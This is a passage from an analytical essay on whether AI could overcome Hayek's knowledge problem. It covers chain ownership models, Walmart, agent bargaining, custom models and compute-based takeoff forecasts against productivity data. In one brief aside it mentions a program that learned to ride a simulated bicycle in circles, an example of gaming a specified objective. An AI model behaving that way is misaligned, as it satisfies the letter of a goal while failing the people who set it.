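| Cafés processed, out of 100 | λ must exceed | λ must exceed, if neglected cafés carry on |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 75 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The steep fall in the middle column comes largely from assuming that the manager and headquarters together earn nothing from a café that headquarters owns but has no time for. A real chain would let the manager run the café. The last column instead assumes that a neglected café is worth as much to the pair as it would be under local ownership. AI that can process more cafés still favours central ownership, but much less strongly.

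Nobody has measured λ or α for a real chain, so it is hard to say which side of the line most businesses are on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that headquarters also saves on communication. A hundred cafés that all deal with one another need 9,900 links, counting each direction separately, but only 100 if each deals just with headquarters. This comparison leaves out the market. Independent cafés that buy milk at the going price hardly need to talk to one another either, as Hayek argued using the example of tin.

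### Cookies and satellites

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then look for signs that decisions are already moving to the centre. Their most striking case is Mrs Fields Cookies, an American chain that used an expert system in the 1980s to run its shops from headquarters. The program forecast how many customers would come and gave each shop instructions on when to mix dough, which cookies to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, who co-founded the company, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

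Walmart did something similar on a much larger scale. From 1987 it linked its stores by satellite to its head office, where managers could then see the sales of each product. By 1991 it had a system that wrote restocking orders for each store and shared sales data with suppliers. Central managers, not store managers, decided what each store would sell.

Over the same period, the share of American retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter in 2017. Other studies that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite find that firms that invest heavily in information technology grow, more in sales than in staff. One would expect this if a firm can copy a good way of working from one branch to the next.

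This is good evidence that computers can help large firms grow, but weak evidence about what advanced AI will do. Nearly all of it predates today's AI. Mrs Fields used hand-written rules, and Walmart mostly collected easily recorded facts, such as how many tins each store had sold, rather than tacit knowledge. Chains also grew because they could bargain with suppliers and sell more cheaply. Many customers may have accepted a shop that knew less about them in return for lower prices.

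A large share of sales also doesn't show who makes the decisions, because a big company can leave many of them to its branches. In 2014 the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues published a study of manufacturers in America and Europe that measured this directly. Firms with better networks for passing on information tended to centralise decisions, while firms with better software for analysing it tended to give plant managers and workers more say. AI can both pass on information and analyse it, so the study suggests it could either centralise decisions or spread them out. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves say researchers have yet to test whether firms that adopt AI take authority away from local managers.

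### Is Walmart a planned economy?

Some writers on the left think the big retailers have already settled the argument about planning. In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski point out that Walmart's stores do not bid against one another for lorries or tinned soup. Head office tells the goods where to go, and Walmart is larger than many national economies that planners failed to run well. They contrast it with Sears, whose chairman Eddie Lampert split the company into about 30 units that competed with one another. Sears went bankrupt in 2018. (It had also been losing customers for years and spending very little on its shops, so the internal market may not deserve most of the blame.)

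Davidson replies with an argument from the economist Murray Rothbard, who wrote in 1962 that a firm can plan only because it can see prices in outside markets. Suppose a supermarket chain bakes its own bread at £1.40 a loaf. Independent bakeries sell the same loaf for £1.20, so the chain knows its bakery is wasting 20p a loaf. If it bought every bakery in the country, it would have no outside price to compare with its own cost. If it also bought the mills, the farms and the gas company, it would struggle even to work out that a loaf cost £1.40. Rothbard concluded that a single firm that owned everything could not calculate at all.

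This is a good reply to anyone who treats Walmart as proof that a whole economy could run the same way. Walmart pays market prices for soup, diesel and shop floors, and it loses customers to rivals when it plans badly. We also mostly see the companies whose plans worked, whereas if a planner for the whole economy failed, there would be no rival to take over. But Rothbard's limit may apply only when one firm owns nearly everything. If one company owned 95% of all bakeries, it could still compare its costs with those of the other 5%, as long as it did not control their prices too. So his argument rules out an economy owned by one firm, but not necessarily one owned by ten enormous firms.

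Davidson's historical example is less convincing. In the early 1920s, General Motors set up controls to send local information to its head office. When sales fell in 1924, the company found it had no reliable figures for how many of its cars customers were buying. Its president, Alfred Sloan, got dealers to send in reports and hired an outside firm to supply data on new registrations. Davidson takes this to show that a firm needs information from outside markets. But the missing information was a count of General Motors' own cars, and Sloan got it by collecting more data at the centre, as a supporter of the compute-centric view would have advised.

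Another part of the story helps Davidson more, because Sloan's senior managers had to justify their plans to the divisions rather than simply give orders. Division staff could use their local knowledge to argue back, so even a very successful planning company did not make head office the only judge of what was true.

### What head office knows

Goldfarb points out in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's work, that knowledge can also travel from headquarters to local businesses. A franchise's manual already tells the local café how to do most things, but headquarters staff know a lot about marketing and supply chains that they have never written down. If AI can copy this tacit knowledge, a café owner might use it to forecast demand and manage stock as well as headquarters does, and then leave the chain.

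In the model, that would raise α, because she could earn more alone. If α rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the coordination gain needed to justify central ownership of two cafés rises from 1.6 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect the gain from coordination to outweigh it when cafés depend heavily on one another. AI could well raise both α and the gain from coordination, and neither they nor Goldfarb can say which will rise faster.

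Goldfarb cites an experiment in which people working alone with AI did as well on an innovation task as teams without it. He also mentions online marketplaces, where Amazon and Shopify provide payments and delivery while millions of small sellers choose what to sell. These companies coordinate sellers without owning their businesses, but the sellers are less independent than this suggests. Amazon decides how high their products appear in a search, and it can see what sells. In 2022 it promised the European Commission that it would stop using sellers' private data to help its own competing shop. Sellers can keep the right to choose what they sell but lose exclusive use of the knowledge that made that right valuable.

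Managers were passing knowledge out to workers long before AI. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* describes a talk in which the economist Glen Weyl discussed Kaizen, the Japanese practice of asking factory workers to keep improving their own jobs. Workers did this better once managers told them how their step fitted into the rest of production. Nobody could teach every worker everything about making a car, so managers had to guess what each one most needed to know. An AI assistant could reduce the guessing by answering whatever a worker asked.

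Ide and Talamàs study a world where everyone can rent the copied knowledge. In their model, workers attempt problems and take the ones they cannot solve to an expert. AI agents all have the same level of skill and can do either job. Suppose that AI agents solve 85% of problems, a human expert solves 95%, and answering a request takes half as long as attempting a problem. The expert can help about 13 agents, because together they bring her two problems, which fill her time. Someone who can solve only 25% of problems alone does better by asking an AI expert for help with the rest.

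Who handles the hard cases then depends on how good the AI is. If it is about as skilled as today's routine workers, it takes over some of their work and more people become experts. If it is about as skilled as today's experts, some experts go back to routine work, and the least skilled people take their problems to the AI. In both cases, the most knowledgeable people still handle the problems the AI can't solve and earn more than before, while anyone whose skill exactly matches the AI's earns less.

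In Ide and Talamàs's model, a machine absorbs a great deal of tacit knowledge, but no single planner emerges, partly because they assume that many competing firms all rent the same AI at the same price. They also treat knowledge as general skill, so nobody in the model has local knowledge. Still, comparing their model with Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's shows that who makes the decisions depends heavily on who has access to the copied knowledge.

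Goldfarb expects advanced AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and the internet did. He notes that about 40% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. He adds that quick spread depends on competition between AI developers and on regulators allowing open models. Governments can also slow it. In July 2026, The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI model 'Inkling'* mentioned abrupt White House restrictions on new closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

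### An agent to haggle for you

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, proposes giving everyone a personal AI agent that learns what its user wants and bargains with other people's agents. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap enough. It usually isn't, because people have to find one another, agree on terms and make sure everyone keeps to them. Governments therefore make crude rules that apply to everyone.

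Suppose a diesel lorry could save £2 by driving down a street where a child has asthma. The residents' agents ask for £3 in total to let it through, so the lorry's agent chooses the longer route. On another street, the residents' agents ask for only £1, so the lorry's agent pays and the lorry drives through. No council has to know about the child. Knowledge and decisions stay local, and prices coordinate the decisions, much as in Hayek's example of tin.

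The difficulty is that people may not ask for their true price. Krier imagines a developer who needs the consent of every homeowner on a street. The homeowners form a club, and each privately enters the least she would accept. The developer then gets a single offer, and if he accepts, everyone receives the same amount. Krier says nobody gains by inflating her figure. But suppose nine owners would accept £4,000 and the tenth wants £7,000. If everyone must get at least what she asked for, the common payment is £7,000. The tenth owner can raise it by asking for £9,000, as long as the developer can afford £90,000 in total.

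Adding people makes this problem worse. In 1990 the economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved that, under fairly general conditions, the chance of completing a worthwhile project of this kind falls towards zero as the number of people who must agree grows. An egg seller who asks too much loses a customer, but a person who asks too much here can stop the whole project. Krier suggests taxing people on the price they claim. This would discourage exaggeration, but it would also charge an old man who honestly cannot bear to lose his view.

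He also admits that somebody has to decide first whether people have a right to clean air or a right to pollute, and he leaves that decision to democratic politics. Poor people may sell their rights cheaply because they need the money. He wants the state to enforce contracts and to forbid things nobody should be able to buy permission for, such as making pathogens. So his proposal needs a strong central authority, though that authority would not set the price of driving down each street.

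It also matters where the agents run. An agent might know that its user will tolerate loud music on Saturday but not on Sunday, which is the sort of knowledge a planner lacks. If one company hosted everybody's agents, it would have that knowledge about the whole town. Krier thinks cryptography could keep it private, and that users would leave an agent that served somebody else. Both would help, but a user may find it hard to leave an agent that has spent ten years learning about her, unless she can take its memory with her.

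### A private model for each firm

Thinking Machines Lab, which cited Hayek against gathering everyone's knowledge into one centralised intelligence, has built a business around the alternative. Its launch post, *Inkling* (July 2026), says the company wants AI to extend "human will and judgment". The company published its model's weights so that others could adapt it. It admits that Inkling is not the strongest model available, but hopes that firms will do better with a model they have trained themselves than with one general model for everybody. It plans to earn its money from services for training and hosting these custom models. It therefore has a commercial reason to prefer Hayek's conclusion, though that doesn't make the conclusion wrong.

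Its main evidence comes from the investment company Bridgewater, which used Thinking Machines' tools to train a Chinese model on its own data and expertise. Bridgewater said the trained model beat leading closed models at a lower cost, according to Reuters' *Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines launches an open-weight AI model* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that the model scored 84.7% on financial reasoning tasks and cost about 14 times less to run, but notes that the two companies did the testing themselves. It also reports a complaint by Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, that firms not only pay for closed models but also reveal their knowledge by using and correcting them.

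If the result holds up, it supports keeping Bridgewater's knowledge away from the big AI companies, but not leaving it with Bridgewater's analysts. The company has put some of the analysts' expertise into weights that it owns and can copy, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would predict. Private models could therefore spread power among firms while concentrating it inside each one.

### Would one AI-run economy still use prices?

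Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that even a single AI system running everything would leave some decisions to local machines, partly because messages take time. Sending a question through optical fibre to the other side of the world and getting an answer takes about a fifth of a second. That delay wouldn't matter to a shop ordering soup, but a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels more than 5 metres in that time. A signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover there has to steer itself. (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give 4.3 to 21 minutes for the round trip, which is closer to the one-way time.) On Earth, delay alone would leave fairly few decisions to local machines.

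Unforeseen events matter more. No plan can list everything that might happen, and many clever machines acting at once would cause events that the others didn't expect. If a pipe bursts in the shop, the local agent should call a plumber without waiting for a new national plan, but it doesn't have to own the shop to do that. In the café model, people need ownership because they work harder when they keep more of the reward, whereas an AI agent that always did its best would need only permission to act.

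Davidson thinks that handing decisions to a machine should not create the usual conflict of interest between an owner and a manager, since machines are not opportunistic. But a machine can fail to do what people want without being selfish, as the program that learned to ride a simulated bicycle in circles did. An owner with a million local agents might therefore keep some of the checks that firms use on people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply that the owner may not need so many agents, and cite studies from 2025 in which a single AI agent did better than several working together. Those studies used short tasks, such as searching for information, where one agent could see everything it needed, so they provide little evidence about an economy.

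Prices could still be useful without separate owners. Suppose a planner has 80 tonnes of tin to divide between a cannery and a solder works, each run by its own agent. At an internal price of p, the cannery's agent wants 100 − 5p tonnes and the solder works' agent wants 60 − 3p. At a price of 10, they take 50 and 30, which uses up the tin. Then a machine at the cannery fails, and its agent wants 16 tonnes less at any price. The planner lowers the price to 8, and the cannery takes 44 tonnes and the solder works 36. This is Lange's trial-and-error scheme with AI agents as the managers.

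A planner who already knew both formulas could work out 44 and 36 directly, without a price. Prices help when local agents learn things faster than they can report them in full. Work by the economist Leonid Hurwicz and others, discussed in Truth on the Market, showed that, under standard assumptions about costs, no other method can reach an efficient allocation with less communication than competitive markets need. This result counts against planning by detailed orders, but it also implies that a planner can reduce communication by using prices herself. It does not cover industries with large fixed costs, where she cannot decide whether to build a factory from a single price.

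Regional electricity grids in the United States already mix central computation with prices. Every few minutes, a central computer collects offers from power stations, works out which ones should run and calculates a price for each of thousands of places. The offers come from separate owners who lose money if they get them wrong. Older electricity monopolies decided which of their own stations to run by comparing running costs, without any offers. Rothbard was therefore wrong if he meant that nobody can estimate a price for something without a market for it. But the monopolies still bought their coal at a market price, and an AI system that owned the mines would have to estimate the price of coal too.

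A central AI could try to infer what coal is worth from what people pay in shops, provided it knew how every industry used coal and kept finding out what customers wanted. Finding that out takes trials, and letting agents bid for the resources to run them would again create something like a market. But a single owner could still overrule any agent, perhaps cancelling a trial just before it succeeded. By contrast, someone who owns her shop can keep selling peppermint ice cream long after a head office would have told her to stop.

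Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also worry that such an owner, controlling much of the economy, could lobby governments and influence what people read. In 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote to a columnist that the risk of extreme concentration was "very real" on the current path, according to Hot Air's *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026). He and Hitzig note that the law need not favor the most efficient arrangement. Competition authorities can block mergers, and licensing rules can keep people in charge of aircraft and surgery. Voters may also want a human judge to pass sentence, even if a machine has better information about the case.

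## How does each view change forecasts of AI's effects?

Under the compute-centric view, forecasters can predict AI's effects largely by predicting computing power. If they hold the knowledge-as-process view, they must also estimate how long customers, patients and machines take to respond each time an AI system tries something. Forecasters who hold different views might therefore agree on how capable AI models will be in 2030 and still expect very different economies in 2035.

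### A gap of ten thousand

Tom Davidson (2023) made an unusually detailed compute-based forecast in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. (He is not the Davidson who wrote about the economic institutions of AI.) He asked how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, weighting each task by its value in the 2020 economy.

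He measured progress by the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = quality of algorithms × computation per dollar × dollars spent

If developers double their spending, buy chips that do twice as much per dollar and find algorithms that need half as much computation, effective compute rises eightfold.

Davidson guessed that, with the algorithms of 2020, developers would need about 10³² basic operations to train AI that could do 20% of the tasks, and 10³⁶ for all of them. Effective compute would have to grow 10,000 times to get from the first level to the second. He drew on how much GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2 after a training run about 300 times larger, and on how IQ varies with brain size. He admitted this evidence was weak and thought any increase from 10 times to 100 million times was plausible.

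Davidson expected that if people did all the research, effective compute would roughly triple every year, which would close the gap in about 8 years. But AI would start to help before then. Once it can do half the tasks in AI research, researchers can concentrate on the other half, so the work goes at least twice as fast. The faster research produces better chips and algorithms, which raise effective compute and let AI do more of the tasks. In a fuller version of the model, this feedback cut the time from 12 years to 5. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with different assumptions, and the median time was about 3 years.

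His personal estimate, after allowing for what the model left out, also had a median of 3 years. He gave a 10% chance to less than four months and a 10% chance to more than twenty years, so the estimate is very uncertain.

### Where the shopkeeper comes in

In this model, judging which customers will pay next week is a cognitive task like any other, and AI can do it once the largest training run is big enough. The model has no separate quantity for local knowledge, but such knowledge does affect the forecast indirectly.

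Davidson accounts for local knowledge partly through the word "readily". In his definition, AI can readily do a task only if firms would profit from adapting their work to it and could adapt within a year if they made this a priority. If a chain would need three years of filming before its system could judge customers, AI cannot yet readily do that job. Better AI might learn enough from one year of film, so Davidson can treat local knowledge as raising the amount of compute needed. This works for knowledge that a more capable system can pick up faster, but not for the outcome of a five-year loan, which any lender has to wait for.

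Practical difficulties in transferring knowledge could also make automation come later but more suddenly. If firms can't hand part of a job to AI without rearranging everything, they may wait until it can do nearly the whole job. AI would then reach the 20% mark later, but the remaining 80% would follow more quickly.

Davidson lists data, practice environments and the lag between developing and deploying AI among the things his model leaves out. He lengthened his estimates by about 30%, a figure he chose by rough judgment, to allow for gathering data, deploying AI in research and moving workers to new tasks. A supporter of the knowledge-as-process view would say that these steps are most of the problem.

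He was also forecasting what AI could do, not what firms would use it for. He expected its economic effects to lag behind its abilities, though he thought AI well above human level might itself remove the delays.

Epoch AI, a research group, programmed this model and put it online, as described in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. Davidson had assumed that spending would jump once the world "wakes up" to AI. In Epoch's own later model, *GATE* (2025), investment instead depends on the returns from future automation, and building factories and data centres quickly costs more. In an optional setting, investors don't know how much compute automation needs and revise their beliefs as results come in.

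Epoch AI says *GATE* leaves out the availability and quality of data and uses a fixed set of tasks, so no new jobs appear as old ones go. Epoch AI also solves the model for a "benevolent social planner" who maximises the consumption of one representative household. It does this, as economists often do, to avoid arbitrary assumptions about markets. But nobody in the model knows anything the planner doesn't, so we can't use its forecasts to judge whether a real planner would have a knowledge problem.

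The December 2025 model from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, relies on measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, rather than a guess about the share of tasks it can complete. It also treats research taste, the ability to choose experiments worth running, as a separate skill. The research agents that dropped their best ideas after small tests seem to have lacked this skill. The model thus includes a tacit skill, but assumes that AI gets better at it as effective compute grows.

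### The part that stays slow

Suppose a retail chain takes 100 days to develop a new lunch. Its staff spend 80 days on recipes, suppliers and prices, then sell the lunch in one shop for 20 days to see who comes back. An AI system does the first part 100 times faster, in 0.8 days. The shop trial still takes 20 days, so the whole project takes 20.8 days and is only 4.8 times faster.

In general, if a share s of the work keeps its old pace and the rest becomes k times faster,

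speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. With a few values of s and k it gives:

| Share that stays slow (s) | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.10 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 34 | 48 |

If a fifth of the work stays slow, making the AI another ten times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 4.8 to 5.0. Halving the slow share would nearly double the speed-up. People who expect very different effects from the same AI therefore mostly disagree about how large the slow share is and whether AI can shrink it.

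The chain could reduce the time spent on customer trials by testing ten lunches in ten shops at once instead of one after another, which would take 20 days instead of 200. This doesn't help if each recipe depends on what customers thought of the last one. The chain could also skip the trial when it is confident enough in its forecast, or find an early sign of success, such as how much soup people leave in the bowl. It has a strong reason to try, because customer trials now account for 96% of the 20.8 days. But making ideas easier to generate can also lengthen the queue for trials, for example if the system proposes 50 promising lunches where a cook would have proposed 5.

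Davidson's model includes a more generous version of the formula. When AI takes over a share x of tasks and people move to the rest, output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). That is Amdahl's law with s = 1 − x and infinitely fast AI. However, he also lets plenty of one kind of work make up for a shortage of another, as when a shop with perfect stock control can afford to be worse at judging credit. With unlimited AI, output can then rise by as much as

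1 / (1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Here ρ is a negative number that measures how well tasks can replace one another, with lower values meaning they do so less well. Davidson's best guess is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3. If AI did half of all tasks, output would rise by a factor of 2 to 8, and if it did three-quarters, by a factor of 4 to 64. The forecast therefore depends heavily on ρ, for which Davidson had only weakly relevant evidence.

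He also expected a shortage of machines to limit output. If AI could do all cognitive work in unlimited amounts but nobody built any more machines, his "wild guess" was that GDP would rise only about sixfold. In his model, once AI does all the cognitive work, only the shortage of machines and equipment holds output back. The model leaves out the 20 days in which customers make up their minds. On the knowledge-as-process view, some of that waiting would remain even if AI ran every trial itself.

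### What does more intelligence buy?

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), proposed that people should ask how much being cleverer helps with each kind of task. He runs Anthropic, so one might expect him to say that it always helps a great deal. Instead he compared intelligence to pilots in an air force, because hiring more of them is little use once all the planes have crews. He listed five things that could be the planes:

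- the speed of the outside world
- missing data
- systems too chaotic to predict
- laws, habits and other human constraints
- the laws of physics

The first two are close to the knowledge-as-process view, since Amodei says that intelligent agents have to act in the world to learn. But he expects intelligence to find ways around most of these limits over time, for example by developing a test on cells that replaces a much slower one on animals. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought he was still too cautious, and doubted that anyone could be confident that such bottlenecks couldn't be sped up or avoided. Amodei had not claimed that they couldn't be, and thought the important question was how fast it would happen.

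He expects it to happen fast in biology, where he thinks a large supply of talented researchers could increase the rate of major discoveries at least tenfold. If AI made the rest of the work 100 times faster, a tenfold gain would require s to be no more than about 9%. His best evidence is that many discoveries came later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Like Kirzner's mother with the marbles, they had not seen what they could do with something they already had, so the delay wasn't due to a slow experiment. This suggests that s is small for having ideas in biology, but it is weaker evidence about the trials needed to turn an idea into a medicine.

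Amodei expects AI to transform science within a decade, but he is less confident about its effects on the economy, where he sees more human constraints and complexity. He is "somewhat skeptical" that AI could solve the socialist calculation problem, and he thinks governments won't and shouldn't hand economic policy over to it even if it could.

### The slower forecasts

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the slow share to stay large in most of the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. In slides with the same title, Narayanan divides the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. In software, language models are the invention and AI code editors an innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use them to make simple apps, and could end with people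 adapting to software made just for them.

Local knowledge matters at every step after invention. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that "much knowledge is tacit in organizations and is not written down". They also think that in many fields AI will improve only with feedback from real use. A model can do well on a test and still be too unreliable for a job where mistakes have serious consequences, and the developer may not learn which mistakes matter until someone uses it.

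The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that AI's effects might be gradual only at first. This is a fair criticism of the historical comparison, since electricity could not design a better power station by itself. It is a weaker answer to the point about feedback, which would also apply to a very clever system.

Tyler Cowen, an economist who grew up reading Hayek and Polanyi, objects to compute-based forecasts for a different reason. In Marginal Revolution's *Austrian economics and AI scaling* (2024), he argued that knowledge is about how the parts of a system fit together, so it makes little sense to call something "3x smarter". He found it useful to start from British technology investor Matt Clifford's remark that most organisations have no "AI-shaped hole".

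Davidson could answer that he needs only a list of tasks that AI can do, not a scale of smartness. But the list assumes that tasks stay much the same when AI takes over some of them, and Cowen argues that a firm may have to change them all together. In the model, that would mean a lower ρ. Cowen was still optimistic about AI because the field was attracting ambitious people and had competition, money and an audience, much like classical music in eighteenth-century Germany. He thought the pace would depend on how quickly people found or created roles that AI could fill.

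### No practice, no singularity

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues most directly against the idea that AI could become good at everything while confined to a data centre. He is responding to forecasts like *AI 2027*, in which full automation of coding leads within about a year to systems better than the best people at every cognitive task. His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. He thinks isolated AI researchers would produce systems that scored ever higher on tests but still failed in the outside world.

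Reed claims that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Programmers leave their work on the internet, including code, corrections and tests, so a model can practise programming. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed writes, "There is no Github for closing a Series B", meaning that no public site records how people raise money for a start-up the way GitHub records how they write software. Training a model on advice about such work is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

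The usual answer is that future models will learn from far fewer examples. Reed replies that this won't help if the number of relevant examples is zero. Simulated practice won't help either, he argues, because the market data don't exist until people act, which is Hayek's point about competition as a discovery procedure. (Reed credits Hayek, though he says in a footnote that others have told him Mises made the point first.)

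His own example is *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but within about five minutes the plan no longer matches the game. He expects much the same to happen to the plans of a superintelligence that has just left the data centre.

This is a good argument that an AI system couldn't learn to run a restaurant without any contact with the outside world, but a system will rarely have no relevant examples to learn from. GPT-4's forecasts of survey experiments suggest that a system that had never opened a restaurant would still know a good deal about customers, though much less about a new kind of restaurant or one particular street.

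Reed also considers a system that is deployed with little knowledge but can learn extremely fast. He doubts that researchers could develop one without a varied set of real problems to test it on. His doubt seems too strong, because they could test learning methods on unfamiliar games, programming languages and sets of files. A method that worked on all of them might also work in a restaurant, though how well is an empirical question.

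Even if Reed is right, AI progress might not be very slow. A company could put the same system into 10,000 restaurants and pool what it learned. A commenter on his essay suggested that a few industries where deployment is easy might supply enough experience for AI's general ability to improve suddenly. Reed thinks the world will almost certainly not look normal in 50 years. His disagreement with *AI 2027* is about where the improvement happens. If most improvement requires customers, watching what AI companies do internally will give less warning than many people expect. Firms and governments with good data will also have more bargaining power than they realise, and AI companies may take over whole trades one at a time to gain experience.

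*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi 2026) criticizes some writers for treating advanced AI as a universal solvent for human institutions. A forecaster who makes this mistake will count a bank or a planning committee only as a source of delay. Some institutions do only cause delay, but others gather information during it, as a bank does when it waits to see who repays.

### A stranger with sixteen hours

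Compute-based forecasters now mostly use measurements from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and said that its set of tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. The January figures implied that the horizon had doubled about every three months since 2024, and later estimates are closer to every four months.

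This is strong evidence that AI can do much longer pieces of work than it could three years ago. But METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need little knowledge of any particular workplace. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR also looked at some real tasks from work on its own software. Outside contractors who were skilled but unfamiliar with that work took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the software.

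If AI is like the contractor, a job that takes a maintainer one hour may be a job of 5 to 18 hours for the AI. With the horizon doubling every four months, AI would make up that difference in about 9 to 17 months, which on the compute-centric view is roughly how long local knowledge delays progress in a case like this. But the contractors could eventually find out what they needed because most of it was in the code, whereas a stranger who spent 18 hours in the corner shop after closing time would not find out who pays.

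A high score may also not reflect some of what a project's maintainers know. Reed mentions a finding that maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming problems.

### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work of more than 100,000 software developers from the first keystroke to the finished product. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using AI. They studied tools that complete a line of code, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that take a task away and finish it alone. With the gains from successive tools added together, they found:

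| Stage of the work | Amount compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

The comparison is slightly unfair to AI. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. Excluding those agents, commits were about 2.4 times as high, still far more than the 1.3 for releases.

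These figures give a rough estimate of s, the slow share. If writing code became 2.4 times faster and finished software came out 1.3 times faster, Amdahl's law puts s at about 60%. For the earliest tools alone, commits rose by 36% and releases by 10%, which puts s at about 66%. The slow share fell a little from one generation of tools to the next, but the difference is too small to support a forecast. With s at 60%, even infinitely fast coding would raise releases by only about two-thirds.

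Demirer and colleagues also estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between human effort and AI's output, which means that they replace each other poorly. Davidson's best guess for tasks in the economy corresponds to about 0.67. If the whole economy worked like software in this respect, his exponent would be 4/3 instead of 3, and automating half of all tasks could multiply output by at most 2.5 instead of 8. The two elasticities describe different things, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how much replacing a guess with an estimate can change a forecast.

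Local or tacit knowledge accounts for only part of what makes software development slow. People also have to read code, which better AI may soon do for them. Demirer told Eastwood that AI can clear a bottleneck as long as "technical or institutional knowledge" doesn't define the process. Finding out what users want also takes time, and here the results are worse for AI. The number of new apps rose in three of the four marketplaces the researchers studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The researchers couldn't tell whether the extra apps were bad or people hadn't found them.

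A supporter of Hayek might not be disappointed by apps that nobody uses. If each app is a trial, most will fail, and one success like the Walkman may be enough to justify the rest. But a big success would also raise total use, and no detectable rise has appeared so far, though three months may be too short to see one.

### Agents without profits

Large companies are adopting AI agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June for the consulting firm McKinsey. Among respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but the share who said it had contributed anything to their organisation's profit before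 interest and tax stayed at 37%.

That figure could have stayed flat despite some progress, because a firm whose gain grew from 1% to 4% would count the same in both years. But the share who called the impact significant and credited AI with at least 5% of profit was also flat, at about 6%. All these answers are respondents' own impressions. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the most successful firms redesign their work around AI instead of adding it to existing work. This is plausible, though McKinsey earns money by helping firms redesign their work.

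In the previous year's survey, about twice as many managers expected AI to reduce their workforce as now report that it did.

### Lasting limit or adjustment lag?

The simplest explanation for all this is that firms need time to adapt. Agents that can work for hours became widely available only in 2025, and most software teams still have the procedures and the number of reviewers that suited slower coding. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas had found that individual workers' productivity gains did not show up in national statistics. In March 2026 he wrote that, after a large upward revision, the newest figures were showing signs of these gains, which would suggest that some of them had only been delayed.

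Electrification is a good precedent for a technology's effects arriving late. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that electric motors provided less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and took about another twenty years to reach half. Many owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big motor and gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and engineers could rearrange the factory.

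But engineers learned how to arrange electric factories by building them and seeing what went wrong. Some of the lag was therefore the time it took to produce new knowledge, which is consistent with the knowledge-as-process view. Supporters of the compute-centric view can reply that a good enough AI system would have designed the right layout quickly. The precedent doesn't settle this, because no such system existed in 1899.

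A firm may also be getting no profit from its agents because today's AI makes too many mistakes. Better agents might fix that without anyone learning more about customers, but until those agents arrived, the problem would look exactly like a lasting limit.

### What would change a forecaster's mind?

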